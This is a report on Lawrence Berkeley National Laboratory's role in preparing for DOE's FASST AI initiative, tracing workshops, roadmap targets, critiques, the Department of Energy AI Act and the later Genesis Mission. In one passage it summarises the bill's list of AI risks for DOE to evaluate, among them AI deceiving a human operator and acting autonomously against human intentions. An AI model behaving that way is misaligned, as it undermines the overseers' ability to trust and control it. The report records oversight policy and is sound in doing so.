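# Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Department of Energy's FASST initiative

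## What FASST proposed and how Berkeley Lab helped prepare the ground, 2019 to July 2024

Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) was a proposal by the US Department of Energy (DOE) to build large AI systems for science, energy and national security. DOE made the proposal public in May 2024 and released a roadmap that July. The work was to take place at DOE's 17 national laboratories, which already had supercomputers, scientific instruments and large stores of data. One of them, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) in California, had by then contributed to five years of meetings and reports on what DOE should do with AI.

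DOE is responsible for nuclear weapons and basic science as well as energy. Its Office of Science funds basic research and oversees ten of DOE's national laboratories. The office also oversees user facilities, which are large instruments and computers open to outside researchers. Pino (2024), in *Emerging Computing Technologies*, counted 28 of them, with nearly 34,000 users a year. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), also part of DOE, maintains the weapons stockpile and oversees the Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore laboratories. FASST was to serve both the Office of Science and the NNSA.

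The University of California runs Berkeley Lab for the Office of Science. The lab's most relevant facilities here are the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), an Office of Science supercomputing center, and the Energy Sciences Network (ESnet), which carries data between DOE's laboratories, instruments and computers.

### The 2019 town halls and the first report

In 2007 the laboratories held open "town hall" meetings about exascale computers, machines that perform a billion billion calculations a second. More than ten workshops followed, and eventually a national program to build the machines. In *AI for Science Town Halls*, Nichols, Stevens and Yelick (2019) described this precedent to DOE's outside advisers on computing and presented a new round of meetings as a search for "the next big thing". The three co-chairs were Jeffrey Nichols of Oak Ridge National Laboratory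 in Tennessee, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and Katherine Yelick of Berkeley Lab.

Four meetings ran from July to October 2019, one at each co-chair's laboratory and the last in Washington. *AI for Science* (Stevens, Nichols and Yelick, 2020), the report on the meetings, puts attendance at more than 1,000. The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (2020), the body of outside advisers, put it at over 1,300, from all 17 laboratories, 39 companies and more than 90 universities.

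Berkeley Lab held its meeting on September 11 and 12. Yelick set out the aims, and the participants then split into twenty sessions by field, from cosmology to the power grid. The second day's thirteen sessions covered methods and infrastructure, including how to learn from scarce data, build known physics into a model, and estimate the uncertainty in its output. Seventeen Berkeley Lab scientists and managers led chapters of the report, the same number as from Argonne. The Berkeley Lab group included Sudip Dosanjh, then director of NERSC, and Inder Monga, the head of ESnet.

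Much of what FASST later proposed had already appeared in the 2020 report. According to its chapter on facilities, DOE lacked the infrastructure and policies to curate good training data, and new computers alone would not make up for this. The chapter calls for searchable catalogs of data and trained models, and for data and computing jobs to be able to move freely between DOE sites within ten years. It lists Perlmutter, the next NERSC supercomputer, and ESnet6, the network's sixth generation, with the first exascale machines as systems that would soon run AI work. DOE had already planned all of these systems, so their inclusion is evidence of what the lab had to offer, not of a new assignment.

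The advisory committee later recommended a major DOE program in AI for science, according to Stevens's slides for a May 2024 talk, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*.

### The 2022 workshops and the second report

The town halls had been organized mostly by field. By 2022, according to Stevens, AI was moving toward fewer, more universal models, especially foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The laboratories therefore organized three workshops that summer around six methods: foundation models, fast AI substitutes for simulations, inverse design, the control of complex engineered systems, robotic laboratories, and AI for programming.

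Berkeley Lab's largest part was in the second workshop, held at the University of California, Davis, from July 26 to 28, 2022. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that sent a speaker, lists the university as host and Berkeley Lab and Lawrence Livermore as co-organizers in its notice *Advanced Research Directions in AI for Science and Security* (2022). Berkeley Lab describes itself as the host, but "co-organizer" seems more accurate. Bert de Jong of Berkeley Lab and Brian Spears of Livermore opened the workshop and gave the working groups their instructions.

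The workshop covered two of the six methods. The first was advanced property inference and inverse design, which means predicting how a material or device will behave from what is known of its structure, and searching for a structure that would produce a desired behavior. The second was foundation models for finding, combining and synthesizing scientific knowledge. Working groups applied these methods to biomedicine, materials, water supply, energy infrastructure and "emerging threats in the AI era", then spent a day on the mathematics, software, data and hardware the methods would need. The workshop took place four months before the release of ChatGPT. Berkeley Lab thus helped run a meeting where the laboratories worked through foundation models, which became the center of FASST, but the agenda does not link any particular FASST idea to the lab.

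The third workshop took place in August at Bowie State University in Maryland. Berkeley Lab's Marcus Noack chaired a session on AI that steers experiments, and his colleague Damian Rouson chaired one on AI for simulation software.

The resulting report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema and colleagues), appeared in May 2023. Its program committee had one member from each of six laboratories, including Jonathan Carter, the associate director in charge of computing at Berkeley Lab. The report lists seven key contributors from Berkeley Lab: de Jong, Rouson, Deborah Agarwal, Silvia Crivelli, Stefan Wild, Mike Sohn and Michael Wetter. Argonne, Oak Ridge and Livermore each had seven as well. Berkeley Lab was a full partner in the report but not its leader; the Department of Energy's catalog entry lists Argonne as the responsible research organization.

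In the report, Carter and colleagues based their case for a large program on the gap between the amount of data DOE produced and its ability to store that data and prepare it for AI. DOE produced more scientific data than almost any other federal agency, and ESnet and related software let its scientists routinely move petabytes (millions of gigabytes). Yet some facilities had too little long-term storage and had to discard data. The data they kept was scattered across stores with different formats and access rules, and almost nobody had prepared it for training large models. Carter and colleagues judged that DOE's data infrastructure lagged behind that of industry, rival nations and even other US agencies such as the National Institutes of Health. They also warned that companies were drawing AI talent away from the laboratories toward work that only partly matched DOE's missions.

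Carter was more upbeat in Berkeley Lab's announcement of the report. He said that experience with large multidisciplinary projects, powerful computers and "data-rich user facilities" put DOE in a unique position to develop and use AI for its mission. He endorsed the report's research agenda, calling it "a bold vision for the future role of AI in science". FASST did not yet exist under that name, and Carter did not mention money or what Berkeley Lab itself would build.

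### The proposal and its four pillars

A White House executive order of October 2023 directed DOE to work with companies, universities and other agencies on foundation models for science, energy and national security. On May 7, 2024, Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST at an AI exposition in Washington. Turk asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). Helena Fu, who directed DOE's office for critical and emerging technologies, said FASST would take on problems that private companies would not or could not invest in.

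The president's budget requested $455 million. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that the plan would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. A former congressional staffer said the laboratories had discussed that level of support in briefings the year before.

The roadmap came out on July 16, a week after two senators introduced the Department of Energy AI Act, a bill to authorize FASST. The roadmap divided the initiative into four pillars: data, computing, models and applications.

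The data pillar addressed the complaint in the 2020 and 2023 reports. DOE would make the data stored at its user facilities AI-ready, meaning cleaned, labeled and formatted for training or testing models. A telescope image or detector reading is of little use for training without a record of how the instrument was set up.

DOE promised a new generation of energy-efficient AI supercomputers. Stevens wanted these to be separate from the machines scientists already used for simulation, because training large models would otherwise crowd out other research. The plan also distinguished training, which needs a few very large machines, from inference (the everyday running of finished models), which needs many smaller ones spread over about ten sites.

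The foundation models were to be "trustworthy", meaning that they would obey the known laws of physics where they should, give reproducible results, cope with noisy input, protect restricted information and be able to justify their conclusions. Stevens sketched one family of models for open science and another for national security, with specialized models for subjects such as materials, biology, the power grid and particle physics. Axios reported Kaushik's concern that a security model trained on classified data would give an adversary a single target from which to extract that data.

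The last pillar, applications, meant adapting the models to particular tasks. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions new battery materials, smarter electric grids and fusion energy. DOE and Microsoft had already used AI to find a battery material that needs 70 percent less lithium, though only as a proof of concept.

DOE made two further claims for FASST, both more about AI safety and governance than science. It said that FASST would produce safe and trustworthy systems, and that building large models would teach the government how such systems behave, giving it expertise independent of the companies. Stevens made the second argument most directly, saying that regulators need deep technical knowledge from outside the industry they regulate and that DOE could supply it as a neutral party. The idea had some basis, since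 the NNSA was already testing commercial models for dangerous capabilities. But DOE also intended to build FASST with industry, and a regulator might reasonably ask how independent its advice would be. The promise of safe models was weaker. Stevens's own slides list, as open questions, how to compare the behavior of different models, how to measure what they know about a scientific field, and how to assess abilities that emerge unexpectedly. Without answers to these questions, DOE would have trouble showing that a model it built was safe.

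### The planners' targets

The most detailed public numbers come from the same slides, which Stevens presented on May 29, 2024, to the advisory committee that had followed the subject since 2019. The numbers are one planner's targets, and neither DOE nor Congress ever adopted them as a budget.

The computing targets are measured in AI exaflops. One AI exaflop is a billion billion low-precision calculations per second. Low precision is enough because training an AI model requires less exact arithmetic than most simulations do. The plan by US government fiscal year, which starts the previous October, was as follows.

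| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Foundation models | Applications | AI exaflops | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Computing power would grow fifty-fold in four years. Stevens hoped to run the full 1,000 AI exaflops on 100 megawatts. He estimated the staff at about 2,000 full-time positions, because much of the work of building and running the models is engineering rather than research.

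According to a rule of thumb in the slides, training takes about six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a small unit of text or data). A model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ calculations, which would take about 104 days at 10 AI exaflops. Training twelve such models a year would require 34 AI exaflops running around the clock, or roughly 100 if the machines ran at a third of their peak speed. A target of 1,000 left room for much larger models and a great deal of inference.

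Stevens put a question mark after the data target of 1,000 trillion tokens over five years, which he split among 15 fields. Particle accelerators, cosmology, fusion, manufacturing and nuclear reactors would supply 100 trillion each, together half the total. Climate would supply 90 trillion, nuclear and particle physics 80 trillion each, and computer science 3 trillion.

Llama 3, the open model that Meta had released the month before, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. FASST's target was about 67 times as large, and the share for accelerators alone was more than six times as large. The comparison slightly overstates the plan's advantage, because Llama 3 was trained mostly on text, whereas many of DOE's tokens would encode measurements and simulation output. Such data can be bulky and repetitive, so a model may learn less from a trillion of these tokens than from a trillion tokens of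 good prose. Stevens expected about 100 trillion tokens in the first few years, which left nine-tenths of the total for later, and he warned that slow data preparation would hold back everything else.

Argonne, not Berkeley Lab, brought these numbers to the committee. Six Berkeley Lab speakers, including Dosanjh and Monga, were on the agenda that afternoon (Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee, 2024), but they took part in the session before Stevens's, which covered DOE's effort to link its instruments, networks and computers into a single research infrastructure. FASST would have depended on such links, and Stevens included them in his diagram of the program, but he did not give locations for the hubs in his list of targets.

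## How Berkeley Lab prepared for FASST, August to December 2024

A month after DOE released the FASST roadmap, Berkeley Lab began holding internal meetings to work out what it could offer. The Office of Science was planning six "AI roundtables" for the autumn, where invited scientists would choose the problems most worth working on with AI. The lab wanted its people to arrive knowing its strengths and what they would propose.

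By its own account, Berkeley Lab had supported machine learning since fiscal 2010, when it put discretionary research money into the Math Foundry, a project that helped lead to its applied mathematics center, CAMERA. It funded another initiative, ML4Sci, in fiscal 2016, and from fiscal 2022 it made a point of supporting machine-learning projects that spanned several research areas.

### The webinars and workshops

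Jonathan Carter, who had served on the program committee of the 2023 report, opened the webinar series on August 15 with an hour-long introduction to FASST for the whole lab. A week later Carol Burns, the deputy director for research, took questions on the lab's own AI strategy. On August 29 Wahid Bhimji of NERSC and Adam Stone of the lab's IT division described the computers and services available for AI research. Sarah Richardson, who combines machine learning with microbial genomics, spoke about AI-ready data on September 12, and Ben Erichson and Marcus Noack covered models for science on September 19. These talks, listed in Berkeley Lab's *AI@LBNL Webinar Series*, addressed three of the four FASST pillars, and the workshops addressed the fourth, applications.

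The lab's Energy Sciences Area held the first workshop on September 26, for chemists and materials scientists. In its invitation, posted by Berkeley Lab, the area said it was acting "in light of DOE's recently announced FASST initiative" and in anticipation of larger meetings at the lab and at DOE. Researchers presented their work and then broke into groups to look for gaps and new uses of AI.

The main event was the AI@LBNL workshop on October 7 and 8. The first day covered what AI might make possible in each scientific field, and the second covered tools that many fields could share. Anyone at the lab could watch the talks online, but researchers had to apply to join the discussions in person. Applicants described a "grand challenge", explained how AI could radically advance it and why it was urgent, listed the data already available, and said why the problem suited Berkeley Lab. Sixteen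 other laboratories could also propose grand challenges, and an idea would be easier to defend if Berkeley Lab already had the data and the right people.

The 13-member steering committee helped choose the participants. Eight members were scientific and technical advisers: Carter and Ana Kupresanin from computing, one person from each of the lab's five other research areas, and one from the IT group that supports research. Two others came from government relations and three from communications, which suggests that the lab was preparing a case for outside support as well as a research agenda. Burns likewise wrote in Berkeley Lab's *Research News November 2024* that the webinars and workshops had helped the lab prepare for discussions with its sponsors at DOE. The newsletter gives an attendance of more than 350, which may include the webinar audiences.

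A second October meeting, an AI science summit on October 24 and 25, had less to do with FASST. Bhimji and Erichson helped organize the summit, which drew over 100 people from universities, companies and national laboratories. Its theme was data that varies in space and time, as in climate science and seismology. In *Berkeley Lab AI Science Summit Fuels Collaboration to Tackle Scientific Challenges*, Bhimji told Vu that many researchers worried about privacy and cybersecurity when they worked with companies. Bhimji thought these worries should not stop them, and that a laboratory that brought researchers and companies together would be well placed to address the problems.

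### What the lab's leaders said

Burns made the lab's clearest public statement in mid-September, in the article that announced the workshop. She said the lab could offer user facilities, large experiments, supercomputers, scientific and mathematical expertise, AI-ready data, and partnerships, and that it hoped to contribute "in a significant way" to AI initiatives across the DOE laboratories. She also wanted the meetings to identify research opportunities and "investments that we need to make".

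Burns expressed interest in FASST but did not ask for a particular part of it or name a sum. The general claim to "AI-ready data" on her list was probably overstated. Berkeley Lab had some well-organized collections, but the 2023 report had found that almost nobody had prepared DOE's data for training large models.

Mike Witherell, the lab's director, appears to have made no public statement of his own about FASST. He and the directors of the other 16 DOE national laboratories did address AI in a joint report, the National Laboratory Directors Council's *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in a Competitive Future* (2024). The directors wrote that DOE could develop "trustworthy, secure, and energy-efficient AI systems" by building on its supercomputers, its scientific and classified data, and its long partnerships with industry. Their argument is close to the case for FASST, but the passage on AI does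 not mention the initiative or include anything specific to Berkeley Lab.

### The roundtables

The six roundtables took place between October 28 and November 8. They covered biosciences and environmental sciences; high energy and nuclear physics; materials and chemical sciences; fabrication science; fundamental energy research; and the user facilities. Each lasted two days and had 25 to 50 participants, according to *AI & ML Strategy and Vision*, a presentation by two staff members of DOE's high energy physics program (Love and Church, 2024). Each group was to name three to five "priority research opportunities" that could guide DOE's programs for the next three to five years.

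Attendance was by invitation, but others could send in ideas. Ngadiuba, Diefenthaler and Ratner, who chaired the physics roundtable, asked physicists at laboratories, universities and companies to fill in a survey beforehand (*Request for Community Input on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The chairs came from Fermilab, Jefferson Lab and SLAC, which are also DOE laboratories.

The physics group is the one whose results are easiest to follow. It received 45 survey responses, which supported more use of AI but complained of a shortage of dedicated money and of people trained in both AI and physics. Respondents also said that some colleagues hesitated to trust AI, because their experiments demand great accuracy. At the meeting in Rockville, Maryland, the group settled on five topics and worked out four of them in detail, as Diefenthaler (2024), in *Update from AI Roundtable for HEP and NP*,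 reported:

- solving inverse problems, which means reasoning back from what a detector recorded to the particles or forces that produced it;
- making discoveries by combining data of different kinds from different experiments;
- designing instruments, electronics and AI software together, so that a detector can select useful data as it arrives;
- building virtual views of systems that nobody can observe directly, such as a particle beam inside an accelerator, from a few indirect measurements.

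The fifth topic, deciding which experiments or simulations to do first, did not get a detailed plan. In the other four, the group repeatedly cited the need for well-kept data, easier access to computing, and careers for people who work between physics and AI. These needs match the data and computing pillars of FASST and what Berkeley Lab had discussed in its webinars. But so many laboratories shared these concerns that the overlap with the webinars is weak evidence of the lab's influence.

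Draft reports from the six groups were due on December 20. Love and Church expected a combined report by mid-2025, but DOE does not appear to have published one. It is therefore hard to tell whether any of the grand challenges from Berkeley Lab's workshop became DOE priorities.

### What the lab could bring to each pillar

Berkeley Lab's possible contribution to FASST depended largely on the five user facilities it runs. The figures below come from the lab's section of the Department of Energy's *Ten-Year-Plans for the Office of Science National Laboratories* for fiscal 2024.

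| Facility | What it provides | Users, 2023 | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC | Supercomputing and data storage | 10,000 | $130 million |
| ESnet | Data network for DOE science | Tens of thousands | About $90 million |
| Joint Genome Institute | DNA sequencing and analysis | 2,373, plus over 22,000 who use its data and tools indirectly | $89.4 million |
| Advanced Light Source | X-rays for studying materials, chemicals and living matter | 1,602 | About $75 million |
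| Molecular Foundry | Tools for making and studying nanoscale materials | 1,090 | About $36.5 million |

Together the five cost about $420 million a year, nearly as much as the $455 million the president had requested for FASST. An initiative of that size would have had to rely heavily on facilities DOE already funded.

**Data.** The Joint Genome Institute produces more plant and microbial genomes than any other institution. The lab also runs the Materials Project, a database of material properties. Barcklay and Vu (2025) wrote in a lab article that these collections and the measurements from the Advanced Light Source had supplied the "critical data foundation" for AI in particular scientific fields. These data would have met only part of the FASST target, because biology and materials were among six fields that together made up about a quarter of the 1,000 trillion tokens Stevens hoped to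 collect. The lab could also have contributed to some of the larger shares, such as cosmology, where it leads the galaxy survey DESI.

Another of the lab's assets for this pillar, the High Performance Data Facility, was still being planned. Berkeley Lab shares the project, which will cost more than $300 million, with Jefferson Lab in Virginia. As of June 2024, the plan was for a central hub with equipment at both laboratories, and for "spokes" at other institutions that would connect to it through ESnet. The hub would store data and support its analysis, while each spoke would serve a particular scientific application. The facility could address the 2023 report's complaint about scattered data in incompatible formats. Its use for FASST is an inference, though, because DOE had planned it for the research infrastructure that links its instruments and computers.

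**Computing.** NERSC's main machine, Perlmutter, was already running AI work, but it was small by the standards of the FASST plan. In 2023, NERSC delivered 42.4 million hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training. Perlmutter's GPUs, Nvidia's A100 model, peak at 312 trillion low-precision calculations a second. At a third of that speed, they would have done about 1.6 × 10²⁵ calculations in those hours. The trillion-parameter model in Stevens's example needed 9 × 10²⁵, so training it would have taken all of NERSC's GPU time for nearly six years. The lab would have needed new machines to take on a large training role. NERSC-10, the project that later produced the Doudna supercomputer, was under way, but DOE intended it for every kind of research that the Office of Science funds.

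ESnet was closer to what FASST needed. Its backbone ran at 400 gigabits to one terabit a second. Sending a petabyte at the lower speed takes about five and a half hours. The network carried more than 1.7 exabytes (1,700 petabytes) in a year. If DOE had spread training data and AI hubs over many laboratories, it would almost certainly have used ESnet to connect them, whether or not Berkeley Lab hosted a hub.

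**Models and applications.** The lab's research on models was modest in scale. Bhimji and six colleagues had studied whether a single neural network, trained on varied examples, could predict the solutions of several kinds of equation and then adapt to new ones. Berkeley Lab presented the work as a test of whether foundation models could speed up discovery. The lab's research covers materials, chemistry, biology, the environment, physics and energy. In energy, it already used machine learning to model and control buildings.

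In the DOE plan, the lab named several of these efforts as major initiatives: NERSC-10, the data facility, automated experiments, and AI and data science in all fields. The lab proposed them during DOE's regular yearly planning and did not mention FASST in its list. The more specific roles, such as training foundation models on genome or X-ray data, or hosting one of Stevens's hubs, are inferences from what the facilities can do.

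### The request for information

On September 12, the day of the lab's webinar on data, DOE issued its *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024), which asked the public how to carry out FASST, including how to use the laboratories' existing assets and work with outside organizations. The questions covered the four pillars, the workforce and governance. Answers were due on November 11. In December DOE reopened the comment period until February 17, 2025. Its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) cited "overwhelming public interest" and several requests for more time.

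Berkeley Lab does not appear to have published an answer. That may mean little, since the lab could advise DOE more directly through the roundtables. One respondent, the software industry association SIIA (2024), told DOE that problems with data from across the laboratories were a significant barrier to new foundation models.

The most probing public answer came from Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who had left a DOE laboratory he does not name and now worked on AI infrastructure in industry. He argued in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...* that DOE was used to leading in supercomputing and had not adjusted to a field led by companies.

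His first point was that DOE no longer bought enough chips to steer the market toward the hardware it wanted. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, had disclosed that four customers accounted for almost half of its quarterly revenue, and each bought more than DOE's science and weapons programs could. Lockwood thought scientists should adapt to the chips that companies were buying. For instance, they should ask what it would take to get useful results at low precision instead of insisting on the high-precision arithmetic of traditional simulations.

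He also thought DOE was too slow. It asked for bids on Frontier, the exascale machine at Oak Ridge, in 2018, and the computer entered the world rankings in June 2022. The AI company xAI, working with Nvidia, had gone from the first rack of an exascale machine to its first job in under three weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Frontier dates cover a whole procurement and the xAI figure covers only an installation. Lockwood also worried about how AI companies would respond to DOE. Traditional suppliers make money by helping customers such as DOE, but AI companies have their own goals and plenty of money, so they might not think a government contract worth the paperwork, and DOE would have to offer them something else.

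Lockwood's third criticism bears most directly on what FASST would build. He wrote that DOE officials used "foundation model" for both general models with trillions of parameters and scientific models with a few billion, which can take only hours to train. He said they promised general models but cited successes with scientific ones. Lockwood saw no reason for DOE to build the large general models. Meta had needed 54 days on an exascale machine to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and Frontier would have needed three to six months, with no time left for other science. He also argued that a larger general model usually beats a smaller one adapted to a single field. He preferred that DOE train small models on its own data and on synthetic data generated by the companies' best models.

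Stevens's plan for separate AI machines partly answers the point about Frontier. But it would have made FASST more expensive, and it does not explain why DOE should duplicate what companies were already building.

DOE answered that companies would neglect much of science. Helena Fu had made this argument when DOE announced FASST, and Love and Church described the initiative as a complement to industry's work. The field covered by the physics roundtable is a good example. Much of its data comes from experiments that would be difficult or impossible to repeat, and a company has little commercial reason to learn how to interpret it. Some of DOE's advisers were concerned instead about openness. One suggestion at an October meeting of BERAC, the committee that advises DOE on biological and environmental research, was that universities or national laboratories should host any foundation model of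 the climate, so that its data would be open to inspection (BERAC 2024).

These arguments are strong for specialized models and their data, and Lockwood largely agreed. They are weaker for a general model with a trillion parameters, where DOE had to rely on its need to handle classified data and on the value of government expertise independent of the companies. This distinction mattered to Berkeley Lab because a FASST built as Lockwood proposed would have needed the lab's genomes, materials data and scientists more than an enormous new computer. If DOE did build one, California would have an advantage that Lockwood did not press. By his figures, a 20-megawatt supercomputer there would have about the same carbon footprint as a 13-megawatt one in Tennessee, the home of Oak Ridge.

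By January 2025, some of Lockwood's ideas had also appeared inside the laboratories. Adolfy Hoisie, a department head at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, still called for investment in "non-commercial AI capabilities". But his *FASST & Related AI Initiatives* (Hoisie, 2025) also outlined a "FASST 2.0" in which DOE scientists would get access to the best commercial models and test them on DOE's own problems before the department decided what to build. One slide showed annual spending on the four pillars totaling $2.4 billion, and a later slide repeated the diagram with question marks in place of the amounts.

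## What became of FASST in Congress and at DOE, July 2024 to December 2026

The bill that would have authorized FASST's funding amounts had already expired when Hoisie replaced them with question marks. To fund a new program, Congress normally passes an authorization law that creates it and sets a spending ceiling, then an appropriation law that provides the money. Congress passed neither for FASST. DOE did receive some new money for AI in 2025, and that November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a larger program with many of the same aims.

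### The Department of Energy AI Act

Senators Joe Manchin, a West Virginia independent who chaired the energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced S. 4664, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), on July 10, 2024. The bill gave DOE 180 days to set up FASST, with the same four pillars as the roadmap. It authorized up to $2.4 billion a year for five years, more than five times the $455 million in the president's budget request. In a statement from the Office of Senator Lisa Murkowski, *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024), Manchin argued that using DOE's existing laboratories and scientists "instead of starting from scratch" would save taxpayers money.

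Under the bill, DOE would have held a competition among the 17 national laboratories to host at least eight AI research centers. Each center would have needed a central research goal and a technical plan for reaching it within seven years. The bill did not guarantee any laboratory a center, but with at least eight available, Berkeley Lab's chances would have been reasonable. The bill also required DOE's strategic plan for FASST to be consistent with the 2023 report that Berkeley Lab and other laboratories had helped write.

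Lockwood complained that DOE used "foundation model" for two very different things. The bill defined it as a model that had at least tens of billions of parameters, applied to a wide range of contexts, and could, perhaps after modification, perform tasks that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A scientific model with a few billion parameters would not have qualified. DOE could still have built one, because the bill also covered "other AI technologies", but Manchin and Murkowski clearly had large general models in mind.

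They also set out FASST's safety aims in more detail than the roadmap had. DOE would have run a program to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI, in consultation with the Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. The program would have started with a list of dangerous abilities, and the bill named seven, including helping to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, writing malware, deceiving a human operator, and acting autonomously against human intentions. The bill also called for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

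The committee rewrote the bill before sending it to the full Senate. The reported version of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) kept most of the program but removed all the sums attached to it:

| Provision | As introduced, July 10 | As reported, November 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending ceiling for FASST | $2.4 billion a year for five years | None |
| AI research centers | At least eight | At least eight, preferably with one on applied energy |
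| Minimum for each center | $30 million a year for five to seven years | None |
| Education and training | At least 10 percent of the money | No set share |
| New researchers to hire and train | At least 500 | At least 500 |
| AI risks to evaluate | Seven | Nine |
| Foreign visitors to the laboratories | No provision | Counterintelligence reviews |

One of the two new risks was the vulnerability of AI systems to data theft or tampering. The other covered any dangers DOE might later identify. The section on foreign visitors applied to people from countries that US intelligence considered direct threats. It was the only part of the new text to authorize spending, which it set at "such sums as may be necessary". The bill contains no explanation of why the committee dropped the $12 billion total for FASST. Dropping the total probably made the bill easier to pass, but DOE would have had to justify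 all of the funding each year without a target set by Congress.

The committee approved the bill on November 19, 2024, and two days later it went onto the Senate calendar, the list of bills that senators may take up. The Senate did not take it up before the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, so it expired, as all unpassed bills do at the end of a Congress. *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists committee approval as the latest action, which could lead readers to think the bill is still pending.

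### The appropriations

Senate appropriators offered much less money. On August 1, 2024, their committee approved a fiscal 2025 energy spending bill with a new $100 million line for AI and machine learning. According to the Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update*, the committee nonetheless expressed support for FASST and recommended that the Office of Science spend at least $160 million on AI across its programs. The budget of the office's computing program, which pays for NERSC and ESnet, would have grown by 12.7 percent, to $1.15 billion.

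Congress never passed that bill. In March 2025 it instead passed a full-year stopgap law that kept most programs near their previous funding levels. The Office of Science received $8.24 billion, the same as the year before, according to the geoscience society AGU (2025). The computing program received $1.036 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. That was about $20 million more than in fiscal 2024, compared with the increase of about $130 million that the Senate committee had proposed, and it left little money for a new AI program.

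In July 2025 DOE got new money for AI through the tax and spending law that Republicans passed under budget reconciliation. The law provided $150 million for DOE to work toward self-improving AI models for science and engineering, mainly by cleaning and preparing scientific data, and $115 million for the NNSA to use AI in its missions. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the law helped pay for some of the first Genesis awards. The purpose of the $150 million closely matches that of FASST's data pillar, but the two sums total only $265 million, about a ninth of what S. 4664 would originally have authorized for a single year.

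### FASST 2.0 and the scientists' AI session

Hoisie's January 2025 slides date from the gap between the two programs. The bill had lapsed 20 days earlier. President Trump had been in office for three days and had revoked the 2023 executive order that gave DOE the task of building foundation models. The four yearly sums in the slides appear to be $700 million for data, $1 billion for computing, $500 million for models and $200 million for applications. They add up to the $2.4 billion in the original bill, which suggests that DOE's planners and the bill's sponsors were working from the same budget. Hoisie doesn't explain the question marks on the later slide, but by then neither Congress nor the new administration had committed to any of the sums.

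Hoisie also lists eleven foundation models that the laboratories might build under the original plan, including models for clean energy, carbon management and environmental science. The outline of "FASST 2.0" has no such list. It begins with nuclear threats, deterrence and "US energy leadership", and does not mention climate or clean energy. The planned tests of commercial models would also help DOE decide which of the four pillars most needed money. The tests were a sensible answer to Lockwood's worry about duplication, since DOE would know what the companies' models could not do before paying for its own.

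The first trial of this approach was to be a "1000 Scientists Jam Session" on February 28, 2025, where laboratory scientists would try OpenAI's leading model on their own research problems. The organizers wanted to know whether "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would make research more productive, and in which fields and tasks. They recommended starting with simple questions and building up. A fusion scientist, for example, might first ask what the model knew about fusion theory and existing reactors, then ask it to explore the effect of one design variable, then of several, and finally ask for a new design.

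The plan was to separate four possible sources of a good answer: what the model had memorized, what it gained from documents the scientist supplied, its ability to reason from these to something new, and the quality of the prompt. That is hard to do when scientists choose their own problems and judge the answers themselves, as they did at this event. Hoisie names Brookhaven as a host but does not list the other laboratories, so the slides don't show whether Berkeley Lab took part.

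### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, and put DOE in charge. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs it. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. A document on Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* page sets a five-year deadline for the national laboratories. There is no agreed measure of scientific productivity or impact, so it will be hard to tell whether the mission has met its goal.

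The mission centers on a shared platform of federal scientific data, supercomputers, AI models and automated laboratories. DOE is to use it to train foundation models for science and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run parts of the research process. DOE also chose 26 challenges for the mission, such as speeding up fusion energy, predicting water supplies and digitizing eight decades of nuclear records. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the mission, argued in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that this was too many. The executive order compares Genesis with the Manhattan Project, which had a single goal. The institute also noted that building a platform for all scientists is a different job from solving particular problems, and that DOE had not said which came first.

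DOE announced the first $320 million in awards in December 2025. They included $30 million for a consortium led by Argonne to build self-improving scientific models, and $40 million for four laboratories to create the American Science Cloud, which will host models and data for researchers. In March 2026 DOE invited proposals for another $293 million. By June it had received more than 5,000, Gil told Axios (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

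DOE selected nearly 300 projects in July (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). In October it added 18 awards, including 12 larger "Phase II" grants worth $159 million in total. Berkeley Lab leads one of the 12 Phase II projects. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new name for AI, gives a first-year total of 297 projects.

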